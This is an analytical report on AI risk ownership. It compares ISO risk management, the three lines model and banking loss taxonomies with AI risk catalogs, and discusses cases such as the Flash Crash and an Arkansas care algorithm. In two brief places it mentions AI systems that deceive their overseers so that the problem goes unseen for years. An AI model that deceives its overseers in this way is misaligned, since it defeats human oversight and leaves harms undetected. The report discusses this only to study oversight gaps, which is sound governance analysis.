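# Do Cause-Based and Harm-Based Risk Taxonomies Leave AI Risks Without an Owner?

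## How a risk category becomes somebody's job

A risk taxonomy is a list of categories that an organization uses to sort the things that might go wrong for it. Banks and hospitals kept such lists long before they used artificial intelligence, and organizations that build or use AI now keep them too. A cause-based taxonomy groups risks by where they come from: data, a model, people or day-to-day operations. A harm-based taxonomy groups them by the damage done, such as loss of privacy, physical injury or fraud. Organizations use both kinds to decide which function deals with each risk. A function is what managers call a standing part of an organization with its own remit. For example, a privacy risk goes to the privacy office and a security risk to the security team.

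Whether assigning work this way leaves some AI risks with nobody in charge depends a good deal on what "in charge" means. Risk management is an old discipline that defines most of what being in charge involves, but its definitions are incomplete.

### From cause to event to harm

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop has a chatbot on its website. The shop cuts its return period from sixty days to thirty, but nobody updates the document the chatbot uses to answer questions. A customer asks the chatbot how long she has to return a dishwasher, and it says sixty days. She brings the dishwasher back on day forty-five, the shop refuses the return, and she loses several hundred dollars.

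The stale document is the cause, the wrong answer is the event, and the lost money is the harm. The same chain, under the names "risk source", "event" and "consequence", appears in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guidelines that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for organizations of every kind. (A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in draft.)

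ISO adds that an event can have several causes and several consequences. The chatbot could give the same wrong answer because the model ignored a correct document or because an employee uploaded last year's version. The answer could cost the customer money and also put the shop in breach of consumer law. Anyone who files the risk under a single category has to choose one of these causes or consequences. Moosa (2007), in *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk*, a textbook chapter on losses in banking, calls the relations among causes, events and effects "complex and indeterminate".

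Where the chain begins also depends on who is looking. Under ISO's definitions, an event can be a risk source. For example, a stolen password is an event to the security team, but it is also a cause of whatever the thief does next. People who write AI taxonomies often list causes and events as harms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) found that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. They also found that a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a harm, next to monetary loss. Pownall and Kanayama think such mix-ups lead companies to neglect present harms, which is plausible, but they give no examples of this neglect.

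ISO defines a consequence as an outcome that affects the organization's *own* objectives. The customer's lost money therefore counts only to the extent that the shop aims to treat customers fairly or the law requires it to. ISO does ask organizations to consider their obligations and the views of outsiders when they decide which risks matter. From here on, "harm" means damage to anyone, including the shop.

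### Four steps from a risk to an owner

Somebody first has to notice the risk. ISO calls this step identification, and its purpose is to "find, recognize and describe" risks. ISO asks organizations to consider sources, events and consequences, and to include risks whose sources are outside their control. A shop that rents its chatbot from a software company should therefore still list the chatbot's faults. Each identified risk goes into the risk register, the organization's running list of risks, which records a category, an owner, a tolerance and controls for each one.

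Then somebody files the entry in a category. ISO's process has separate steps for identifying, analyzing, evaluating and treating a risk, but none for classifying it. The guidelines apply to any type of risk in any industry, so they don't include a standard set of categories, and each organization supplies its own or borrows one. This is slightly odd, given how much the choice matters. An organization that sorts by cause would file the chatbot entry under "data", while one that sorts by harm would file it under something like "customer loss".

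The category then determines which function handles the risk. For banks, Moosa assigns litigation to the legal department, compensation claims to human resources, system failures to IT, and errors in the books to accounts. In the shop, a risk labelled "data" would go to whoever looks after data quality, while the same risk labelled "customer loss" would probably go to compliance.

Finally, the organization sets a tolerance, controls and reporting for the risk. A tolerance is the amount of risk the organization will accept, such as one wrong answer about returns in ten thousand. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies the risk, such as a weekly check of the chatbot's documents against current policy. ISO notes that controls may not always work as intended. A treatment plan in ISO's sense also covers who is accountable for approving it and carrying it out, the resources they need,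 how they will measure performance, and what they must report.

The possible treatments apply at different points on the chain. ISO's list includes removing the risk source, changing the likelihood of the event, changing the consequences, sharing the risk through insurance or contracts, and knowingly accepting it. A data team can remove the source by fixing the document. A compliance team cannot easily do that, but it can reduce the consequences by telling the shop to honor the sixty days. The category chosen in the second step therefore also limits which treatments the eventual owner can readily use, even though nobody decided on that limit.

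### The functions, and which of them may own a risk

Organizations divide the work differently, and a modest-sized one would have perhaps half of the functions below. Each function is listed with its usual responsibilities.

| Function | Usual remit | What it would look for in the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects systems and data from attackers | Ways to make the chatbot reveal or alter records |
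| Privacy | Governs how the organization collects and uses personal data | Customers' details in stored chats |
| Compliance | Keeps the organization within laws and regulations | Misleading statements to consumers |
| Fraud | Detects and stops deception for gain | False refund claims made through the chatbot |
| Data governance | Sets rules for the quality, origin and upkeep of data | The stale returns document |
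| Model risk management | Validates quantitative models and monitors them in use; best developed in banks | Error rates before and after launch |
| Product | Designs and runs what customers use | Whether customers get a useful answer |
| AI safety | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, mostly at companies that build them | Behavior of the underlying model that nobody intended |

Most of these functions are older than the AI systems they now deal with. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, written around the time the European Union passed its AI Act, described some organizations as adapting existing functions, such as data governance, privacy and cybersecurity, and others as trying to build new ones for AI alone. Its expert panel disagreed about which approach makes sense. David Hardoon, then head of a data company,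 said most of the risks are not specific to AI, while Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova called them unique in many ways. If Hardoon is right, the existing functions need little more than some training, but if Prasad is right, some risks will fall outside all of their remits.

Many organizations do not let most of these functions own risks, because they follow the three lines model, a scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by a risk-software vendor, traces the model to 2003, when Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international association, made the model widely known in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. It replaced the 2020 text on July 8, 2026, according to IIA's *Statements of Position*. That revision kept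 the core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

Under the model, the business units that make and deliver the product are the first line, and they own the risks. Risk functions such as compliance are the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the business units. Internal audit is the third line, which checks the work of the other two and answers to the board. The board sets the organization's appetite for risk. In the shop, the online sales team runs the chatbot and owns the risk that it misinforms customers. Compliance asks the team whether it tracks the chatbot's errors and how often they occur. Some months later, an auditor checks whether the team tracked them.

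In the third of the four steps, the privacy category goes to the privacy office. But *Operational Risk* (2026), a practitioner's guide, places compliance, legal, information security, privacy and model risk management all in the second line, and adds that the second line "does not absorb first-line risk ownership". The function whose name matches the category is therefore usually one that the model bars from owning the risk. Wolters Kluwer's *Do you have the right risk owners?* (2018) describes it as a common misconception that risk managers own the risks they manage. A register could list "compliance" in the owner column while the rulebook assigns ownership to a sales team that has never opened the register.

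The conflict is sharper for some functions than for others. In the 2020 version, the IIA described the lines as roles rather than boxes on an organization chart. It allowed one team to hold roles in both of the first two lines, but insisted that "responsibility for managing risk remains a part of first line roles". Information security is the obvious example of a mixed team. As Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, it designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges other people about theirs. A security team can therefore fully own a risk, unlike a compliance team that only advises.

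Marks, who writes on governance and has criticized the model since its early versions, goes further and doubts that it changes any decision a board would make. That seems too strong, since a rule about who may own a risk affects who ends up owning it. But the model's record is mixed even in finance, where it developed. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, reports that problems large and small kept occurring, leading people periodically to see the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both.

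### Duty, information and means

ISO asks top management to identify individuals with "the accountability and authority to manage risk", and calls them risk owners. An older ISO vocabulary from 2009, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, has "person or entity" instead of "individuals". The change matters for taxonomies because they assign risks to functions, not individuals. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, a text for risk practitioners, takes the strict view that giving accountability to a department "will circumvent ownership". This is a fair worry, because in a department of forty people everyone can assume that a colleague is handling the risk. An organization can address this by naming the head of the function, so from here on "owner" covers both a person and a function.

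A more serious gap is that the definition doesn't mention information. It requires a risk owner to have accountability, which means answering for the outcome, and authority, which means having the right to give orders. ISO does cover information elsewhere, as a general principle and as a resource that management should provide, alongside skills and training. But a manager could fully meet the definition of a risk owner without ever seeing one of the chatbot's conversations.

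Authority is also not enough, since a person can have the right to order a change that nobody in the organization knows how to make. ISO's quality standard for railways handles this better in its definition of a related role, the process owner. The definition, quoted in *Process owner* by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, makes the owner answerable for the process's performance as measured by indicators, and gives the owner "the authority and ability to make necessary changes". The indicators provide information, and "ability" means the owner must be able to make the changes as well as order them.

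From here on, this report applies its own test, which borrows from both definitions but does not come from ISO. A risk has an owner only if one function has the duty to act, the information to see the problem, and the means to change it.

A function has the information if reports of the problem reliably reach it, whoever compiles them. It has the means if it can get another team to make the change, not just ask for it. A stricter reading of the test would fail almost every function, because none in a large organization gathers all its own information or makes every repair itself. For example, the sales team needs an engineer who will edit the chatbot's document store this week, but it doesn't need to know how to make the edit. For deceptive model behavior, meaning behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, the information condition is likely to be the hardest to meet,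 because the overseers may hold those false beliefs too.

A risk is unowned if no function meets all three conditions for it. In the simplest case, nobody has been named as responsible for it. If the shop's register has categories only for security, privacy and fraud, an honest mistake about return periods fits none of them, and no function has the duty to look for it. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* warns that risks without an owner may go unnoticed.

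A nominal owner is harder to spot than a blank entry. The register names a function, but that function lacks the information or the means to manage the risk. Suppose the shop names compliance. Compliance receives a quarterly summary of complaints, in which a few disputed dishwashers do not stand out, and it has no power to correct the chatbot or switch it off. This may well be worse than a blank entry, because the risk looks fully covered on paper and people are less likely to ask who should own it.

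A risk is split when several functions each hold part of it. Data governance has the duty to keep documents current, the product team reads the chat logs, and only an engineer in IT can change what the chatbot retrieves. Each may do its work well while the chatbot keeps promising sixty days. A split risk can still have an owner. If the product team also had the duty and could get the engineer to act, it would pass the test, and the others would be helping. *Risk owners and control owners* recommends a single owner for each risk for a similar reason, so that one person can speak with authority about the response.

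Auditors usually try to remedy split risks through better coordination. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues that enterprise-wide risks are harder to detect when functions don't share information, and cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. In 60% of organizations, work on an integrated approach had not started or was at an early stage, and only 9% of respondents reported a mature one. Wolters Kluwer sells software to audit and risk teams, so it has an interest in the finding, and the survey covered how functions share assurance work in general, not AI. Still, it suggests that an organization with a split risk should not count on its functions to tell each other what they know.

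Anyone with access to a risk register needs only a few minutes to find the entries with no owner. Finding the nominal owners and the split risks takes longer, because the register lists the owner's name but usually not what that owner can see or change. Somebody has to ask the compliance team when it last read a chat log and whom it would call to get the chatbot corrected.

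## What banks learned from sorting risks by cause, event and impact

Banks have argued for more than twenty years about how to sort operational risks, and they have recorded their losses over that time. Operational risks include typing errors, embezzlement, crashed payment systems and most other things that can go wrong at a bank, apart from bad loans and falling markets.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes common banking standards for national authorities to adopt. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, in force since 2023, defines operational risk by four causes of loss: processes, people, systems and external events. But when a bank records a loss, it files it under one of seven event types.

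| Event type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Embezzlement, bribes, trades that a trader hides |
| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination, injuries at work |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive sales, breaches of privacy, model errors |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Software crashes, power cuts |
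| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors, missed deadlines, vendor disputes |

The list somewhat mixes causes and harms with events. Internal and external fraud differ only in who committed them, and damage to physical assets is a kind of harm.

### Why banks recorded events

The committee wanted the list mainly to set capital, the money a bank must keep to absorb losses. Its *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001) asked the industry to comment on a capital charge for operational risk. A charge based on past losses needs a record that lists each loss once, with its amount and date.

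Under the current standard, larger banks average their yearly losses over ten years and multiply the average by 15. They compare the result with a figure that reflects the size of their business, and if the loss figure is higher, they hold more capital. A €20 million loss that somebody recorded twice would add €2 million to the yearly average and €30 million to the loss figure. (The European Union has switched off this link between losses and capital, but its larger banks still have to keep the records.)

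Events suit this kind of bookkeeping because they happen on particular days, whereas a cause may have been around for years and contributed to a dozen losses. Moosa cites Peccia, who thought sorting by cause invited errors and double counting, and preferred to sort losses by where they hit the bank's results. According to Cech's *Causal Taxonomy*, practitioners had lists of causes from the beginning but put them aside as the discipline developed around events. The financial crisis revived their interest in causes.

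The four causes also don't correspond to the seven event types. "People" can lead to embezzlement, a strike or a typing error, which are three different event types. The Basel Committee describes the same problem with climate risk. A storm can damage a branch, a power cut can stop the bank's services, and customers can sue over misleading claims about a green investment. These losses fall under three event types, although climate change could cause all of them.

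People who write about losses also mix causes and events. Moosa's table of famous losses has a column for the cause, where the entry for Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995, is "Rogue trading and management incompetence". Rogue trading is an event, which a bank would file under internal fraud, but management incompetence is a cause and has no event type.

This matters for ownership because, as Moosa argues, a manager who wants to reduce losses needs to know their causes. The Basel standard does require banks to describe the causes of each loss, in more detail for bigger losses, and to group losses with a common root cause into one event. If thieves steal customer records and defraud five hundred customers, the bank records a single event. Someone therefore has to work out the causes of losses even to compile a list of events.

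### ORX builds a list from the banks' own lists

ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, surveyed 44 of the world's largest financial companies for *Developing an industry risk taxonomy*. It found that by 2018, 90% used more than the seven Basel types. Many had started by adding a layer of detail beneath those types. Others had written new lists, typically with twice as many top-level categories.

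Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues, in *An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*, give two reasons for the change. Firms had become much more worried about conduct (treating customers or markets improperly), cyberattacks and third parties (outside suppliers), and they had shifted their attention from measuring capital to managing risks. The researchers combined 58 taxonomies that large institutions were already using into a reference list, then checked it against two more. The list has 16 top-level risks and 61 more detailed ones. The data alone did not settle every category, so industry experts sometimes had to help separate overlapping risks.

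ORX's 2018 version of the list shows what firms had added, with top-level categories for model risk, third parties, data management, information security and financial crime. In the Basel list, model errors are an example under product flaws, and suppliers come at the end of the execution category. Conduct was harder to place, and some firms treated it as a theme across other categories.

Many of the new categories share their names with departments. A large bank usually has a legal department, an information security team and a financial crime team, so it is obvious which team should handle a risk in one of these categories. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, since ORX notes that firms build taxonomies into their committees and sometimes into their organizational structures. But a list that researchers compile from firms' taxonomies will also tend to omit risks the firms overlooked,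 because few banks would have had a category for a risk that no bank had a team for.

Firms also disagreed about whether certain themes were risks themselves or causes or impacts of other risks. After ORX published its event list in 2019, it concluded that firms would understand and use the list better with causes and impacts beside it. ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) drew on information from 50 firms. It follows the "bow tie" model, a diagram with causes on the left, an event in the middle and impacts on the right.

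Most firms' cause lists still contained the four Basel causes, sometimes with additions. Their impact lists had changed more. Only a small percentage of firms recorded financial impacts alone, and the rest also recorded impacts such as damage to reputation or effects on customers. A loss could now be listed by cause, event and impact, and nobody had to decide which was its "real" category.

### The European list leaves causes out

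The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks in the European Union, instead kept the seven Basel event types and divided them into 26 categories in its *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025). The list became law on September 23, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

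The EBA considered adding causes but decided against it, reasoning that the categories and a set of "attributes" already gave enough detail to identify the main causes. An attribute, or flag, is a label that can apply to a loss of any type. Each loss has exactly one category but can have several flags.

Some of these flags in effect record causes. The EBA's draft had a cyber category, but the EBA replaced it with a flag because cyber losses could fall under several event types. It also turned Basel's category for vendors and suppliers into a third-party flag. The EBA's argument for leaving causes out therefore works only if banks use the flags properly.

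The EBA also says its list is exhaustive without a residual category, a class for anything that fits nowhere else. This is true of the seven types but less true of the 26 categories below them. One of those categories covers legal breaches "other than those specifically assigned" elsewhere, and another is called "Other external events", so a bank can file every loss somewhere on the list without understanding the loss.

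The industry had doubts about the draft. ORX questioned whether the categories were mutually exclusive and warned that inconsistent filing could give the data "a false sense of accuracy". Another response, *EBA Operational Risk Consultation September 2024* (2024), objected that international banks would have to maintain several taxonomies. The EBA then made several changes, and in *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) ORX welcomed the final list as closely aligned with its own. A single worldwide list still looks distant. In *EBA supports global op risk taxonomy, but it won't happen soon*, Sharif and Alexander (2026) report that the EBA favors one but that other jurisdictions have different priorities.

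### One failed payment system on three lists

Suppose a bank rents its payment software from a vendor. The software crashes for two days, salaries arrive late, and customers miss their rent payments. Their landlords charge late fees, and the bank reimburses customers €600,000 for the fees.

None of the lists names a function, so the last column below is an inference from what each function usually does.

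| List | Where the loss could go | Function likely to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Systems, or external events because the software is the vendor's | IT, or the team that manages vendors |
| Events, Basel | System failures, or vendors and suppliers | IT, or the vendor team |
| Events, ORX (2018) | Third party, technology or business continuity | The vendor team, IT or the continuity team |
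| Events, EU | Infrastructure and system failure, with third-party and technology flags | IT, with the vendor team able to find it by its flag |
| Impacts, ORX | Client and customer, and financial | Customer service or compliance, and finance |

The cause list leaves the most room for argument. If the bank chose the vendor carelessly, somebody could reasonably file the loss under "processes" instead and send it to whoever approves contracts. The EU list leaves the least room. Its legal text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), puts the EBA list's "external support failures" under system failure and requires both flags when the vendor supplies technology.

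But even a correctly filed loss may have no owner. IT sees the outage but cannot repair the vendor's software. The vendor team can threaten to end the contract, but it may not hear about the small failures that come before a big one. Customer service hears from customers but can only send refunds. Each function has part of what an owner needs, so this is a split risk.

Banks can also find an owner through the business line where the loss arose. The EU rules require at least one flag for that line, which here would be retail banking. Under the three lines model, the retail business owns the risk whichever category the loss ends up in. The register in effect classifies each loss by both category and business line, so a mistake in one need not leave the risk unowned. This isn't a complete solution, since Moosa points out that the business lines in the Basel rules may not match how a bank organizes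 itself.

Small changes to the story would remove the loss from the records. If the vendor paid the €600,000, the Basel Committee would not count it as a loss to the bank. If the bank had wrongly charged the fees itself and returned them within the same accounting period, it would also have no operational loss to record. In each case the customers would still have gone two days without their wages. A function that relied only on loss data would not learn of either case.

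### Boundary rules and deep dives

Banks settle many disputed cases with boundary rules, which are written instructions for losses that fit more than one category. For example, when a borrower lies on a loan application and then defaults, the loss is both fraud and a bad loan. Under the Basel standard, the bank leaves the loss out of its operational loss records if it has already counted it in its capital for credit risk, and includes it otherwise. This prevents double counting without requiring the bank to decide which kind of loss it is.

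Other rules divide neighboring categories. The European Commission text puts data theft by outsiders under external fraud, improper disclosure of confidential information under data privacy, and poor upkeep of data under data management. It classifies an error in a model's design as "model methodology" and the use of a sound model in the wrong context as "model implementation and use".

When none of this settles a case, the bank must choose the "most relevant" category. The rule provides no test of relevance, so two careful banks could put identical losses in different categories, which is close to what ORX had feared.

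ORX also supplements its definitions with deep dives, longer notes on contested themes. After more than 60 members answered a survey about the taxonomy, ORX issued new guidance in 2023 on third-party failure, vendor fraud, control failures and AI, among other topics. Firms evidently still needed help with supplier risk four years after the event list came out, although that risk had helped prompt the list.

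The extra detail seems to help. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports that in the first round of shared loss data to use ORX's taxonomy, many important risks, including third-party risk, became visible only through the detailed categories and flags. This is modest evidence, because the data were partial and ORX was assessing its own product.

Boundary rules specify where to record a loss but don't assign responsibility for preventing the next one. European regulators address that responsibility separately. A consultation by the EBA (2026), open until December 31, covers the roles of a bank's management body, senior managers and independent operational risk function.

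### What carries over to AI

The filing methods should carry over to AI fairly well. An organization can record a failure once, as an event, and keep its causes and impacts in separate fields. It can use flags for themes that cut across categories, such as "vendor's model", and write down its boundary rules before people argue about a particular case.

If the appliance shop's chatbot belonged to a European bank, for example, an error caused by a stale document would suggest the category "data management", while one caused by the model ignoring a correct document would suggest "model methodology". The customer's complaint would suggest "client mistreatment". The bank would have to pick one category, but it could flag other aspects of the incident. The European Commission text already mentions AI under "model methodology", but only in a remark that an error due to AI "could fall under the scope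 of model risk".

The banks' loss history is harder to copy. Moosa reports that when the Basel Committee collected losses for 2001, 89 banks supplied 47,269 events worth €7.8 billion. External fraud made up 43% of the events, and execution failures made up 29% of the amount lost. The EBA later used historical losses to decide which categories were large enough to keep. It also kept some small categories because it expected their losses to grow. An organization writing its first AI risk list has no such loss record of its own, so it would have to rely on that kind of judgment for nearly every category.

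Banks also had fraud teams, legal departments and IT before ORX compiled its categories, so the categories mostly described work that somebody was already doing. AI safety teams, however, exist mainly at companies that build models. If researchers combined the current AI risk lists of sixty ordinary companies, several categories in the resulting taxonomy might have no team responsible for them.

Loss records also depend on somebody noticing the loss. The Basel standard asks for both the date an event happened and the date the bank became aware of it, but the bank can't record either until it is aware. The gap between the two dates is perhaps an hour for a crashed payment system, but could be years for an AI system that misleads the people checking it. Until the bank noticed, the loss data would contain nothing about the event for any function to act on.

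## Sorting by cause: which functions end up accountable

Banks ended up sorting losses by event and recording causes in a separate field. Several well-known lists of AI risks start with causes instead. Starting with causes makes some sense for a technology with a short loss history, because an organization can look for weaknesses in its data or its models before it has lost anything.

### The main lists

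The largest collection comes from a group based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. They sorted the risks by harm in a Domain Taxonomy and by origin in a Causal Taxonomy. The Causal Taxonomy has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system caused the risk.
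- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment, the point at which somebody puts the system to use.

Each part also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases, and every risk gets exactly one label per part. The appliance shop's outdated returns document would count as human, unintentional and post-deployment, because an employee forgot to update it while the chatbot was running. If the chatbot had ignored a correct document, the entity label would change to AI and the other two labels would stay the same.

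These labels do little to identify who should deal with a risk. "Human" covers the forgetful employee, a hacker and an engineer at the software vendor, who have nothing in common in terms of the shop's departments. "AI" is even less helpful, because an AI system can't be a risk owner, so some function has to answer for it. However, Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomy to describe how existing lists explain risks, not to divide up work.

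Another catalog, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the work of engineers. It collects risk sources for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and uses the term "risk source" much as ISO does. A source can be technical, something people do or fail to do, or a flaw in a safety measure, such as a test that does not measure what its designers think it does.

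Most of their groups follow the stages of a model's life: data, training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Others cover attacks, cybersecurity and the behavior of systems that pursue goals. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the groups as a search aid, not a taxonomy, and accept that some sources belong in several. They wrote the safety measures from the viewpoint of an engineer on the AI provider's model safety or system safety team. That viewpoint is reasonable for a company that builds models, but the appliance shop has neither team.

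*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses that relies on news reports. Hoffmann, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six "mechanisms" of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Remedies Hoffmann discusses |
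|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images | Bans, or strict rules where society accepts the harm, as in defense |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Limits on outputs and on access |
| Attacks | Somebody breaks or manipulates the system | Security that assumes parts of the system will fail |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Testing, and ways for people to challenge decisions |
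| Failures of human oversight | People who should catch the system's errors miss them or go along with them | Better interfaces and working conditions |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where somebody put it | Impact assessments before deployment |

A mechanism isn't quite a cause in ISO's sense, since it can cover much of the path from cause to harm. But it helps identify an owner, because remedies differ so much between mechanisms. Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failures in 89 of them. That figure doesn't measure how common AI failures are, because journalists prefer some kinds of incident to others.

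ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023 as guidance on managing AI risk. An annex also lists seven sources of risk: the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware, the system's life cycle, and the readiness of the technology. Several of these are conditions more than faults. A highly automated system might run for years without trouble, and no department could repair its level of automation, although somebody could decide to lower it.

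A company could also use a much shorter scheme that sorts AI risks into data, model, human and operational. These categories resemble the four causes in the Basel definition of operational risk, but they leave out external events, so an attack by an outsider has no obvious category. Most companies would probably still prefer this scheme to the MIT one for everyday use, because its labels sound like team names.

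### From source to function

The functions in the table below are inferred, as they were for the banks' lists. The table starts with the four sources in the short scheme and adds two that that scheme handles badly.

| Source | Examples | Function likely to receive it | What that function can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Outdated documents, biased or missing records | Data governance | The data, and the rules for keeping it current |
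| Model | Training errors, wrong or unexplained outputs | Model risk management in a bank, engineering or product elsewhere | The choice of model, its tests and its limits |
| Human | Staff who approve bad outputs without checking | The business unit that uses the system, with human resources for training | Training, staffing and time for checks |
| Operational | Hardware faults, failed updates, poor monitoring | IT | Repairs, updates and backups |
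| Attackers and misusers | Stolen data, attempts to get around safeguards | Security or fraud | Access, filters and accounts |
| The setting | A working tool that disrupts other work | Product, if anyone | Where and how the organization uses the tool |

Data and attackers have the clearest owners, because data governance and security teams already deal with similar problems. The setting has the least clear owner. A product team might notice that a tool disrupts somebody else's work, but few product teams are formally responsible for checking.

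### What the owner of a cause can do

The main advantage of sorting by cause is that the owner can often change whatever produces the harm. The shop's data team has to correct the returns document only once, while compliance would have to honor the sixty-day promise for every misled customer. The data team can also compare the document with current policy before anyone complains, so it may well have both the information and the means that a risk owner needs.

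This only works if the organization picks a useful cause from what may be several. Hoffmann describes an investigation by the US road safety regulator into crashes of cars with driver-assistance software. In many of the crashes, the software handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Labeling such a crash "driver inattention" would be fairly accurate, but it would assign the risk to whoever writes the instructions for drivers, and instructions can't give a driver more time. The regulator attributed part of the inattention to the manufacturers' design choices, which a design team could change.

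Some causes are outside every function's control. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not determine them. According to Hoffmann, however, many states require doctors to consult the tool, and police in some states can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licenses therefore follow the score closely, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medication they need. A clinic could correctly classify this problem as "human oversight" and assign it to its medical director, but the director cannot change state law and so would own at least that part of the problem in name only.

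### When every part works as intended

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast, an event known as the Flash Crash. That September, a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced much of the fall to automated trading.

In their account, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no regard to price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts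 but increased their holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster and prices fell further.

Each program did roughly what its designers wanted. A model validator at the fund could have confirmed that its program sold 9% of volume, and validators at the trading firms could have confirmed that theirs avoided holding too many contracts. None of them would have found the loop, because it existed only when the programs traded together. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard responded to the event, so it worked without anyone knowing the cause.

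A program that ignores prices is arguably badly designed, which would make the fund's model the cause and the fund the owner of the risk. But selling at a fixed share of volume is usually harmless, and the fund couldn't test how dozens of other firms' programs would respond on an afternoon when traders were nervous.

The same thing can happen with one system inside one organization. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. Hoffmann cites an evaluation that found ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, twice as many as before. Officers were then slower to reach people who had called 911, and less likely to arrest a suspect. This harm could occur even with the microphones, the software and the dispatchers all working properly.

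The Chicago case would be hard to enter in a cause-based register because there is no defect to record. It could be called "integration harm", but no department is in charge of integration, and the team that runs the gunfire system might not see response times for other calls. Whoever is responsible for emergency response times would see the problem much sooner.

The research lists also contain little about interactions. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they could code, or roughly 310, under "other" because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. Because this category mixes real interactions with vaguely described risks, the 21% doesn't measure how many risks lack an owner. Slattery and colleagues add that the existing taxonomies rarely explained how such interactions happen. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems acting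 together, which is the category closest to the Flash Crash.

### When nobody knows the cause yet

The regulators' account of the Flash Crash was incomplete. In 2015, almost five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, over large sell orders he had placed that day intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though people still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. His case makes the crash a less clear example of parts all working as intended, but it also shows how long a cause can take to emerge. An exchange that had to identify the cause before pausing trading would have acted far too late.

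A case in Arkansas unfolded more slowly and did more lasting damage. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive, based on a health questionnaire. Hoffmann reports that many recipients had their hours cut drastically although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the program's beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

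Before the lawsuit, someone sorting the complaints by cause could plausibly have blamed wrong questionnaire answers (a data problem) or assessors who filled in the forms carelessly (a human problem). The agency might also have chosen to spend less, in which case the system was working as intended. Each cause points to a different owner. While people went without care, each owner could honestly have replied that the fault was probably elsewhere.

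These people needed somebody who could restore their hours first and look for the reason afterwards. Hoffmann recommends something similar, a complaints procedure at the organization using the system, with a human review of the decision. A reviewer can see that a patient's care has halved while her health hasn't changed, and can correct that without reading any code. An organization that sorts by cause could still set this up, but it would have to name an owner for the period before the cause is known, and the cause categories don't indicate who that should be.

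In 48 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's random sample, nearly a quarter, the available information did not show whether a developer had built the system to cause harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. Hoffmann worked from public reports, so it is hard to say how often causes stay unclear in general. An organization with access to its own systems and logs should be able to identify the cause more often, at least when it built the system itself.

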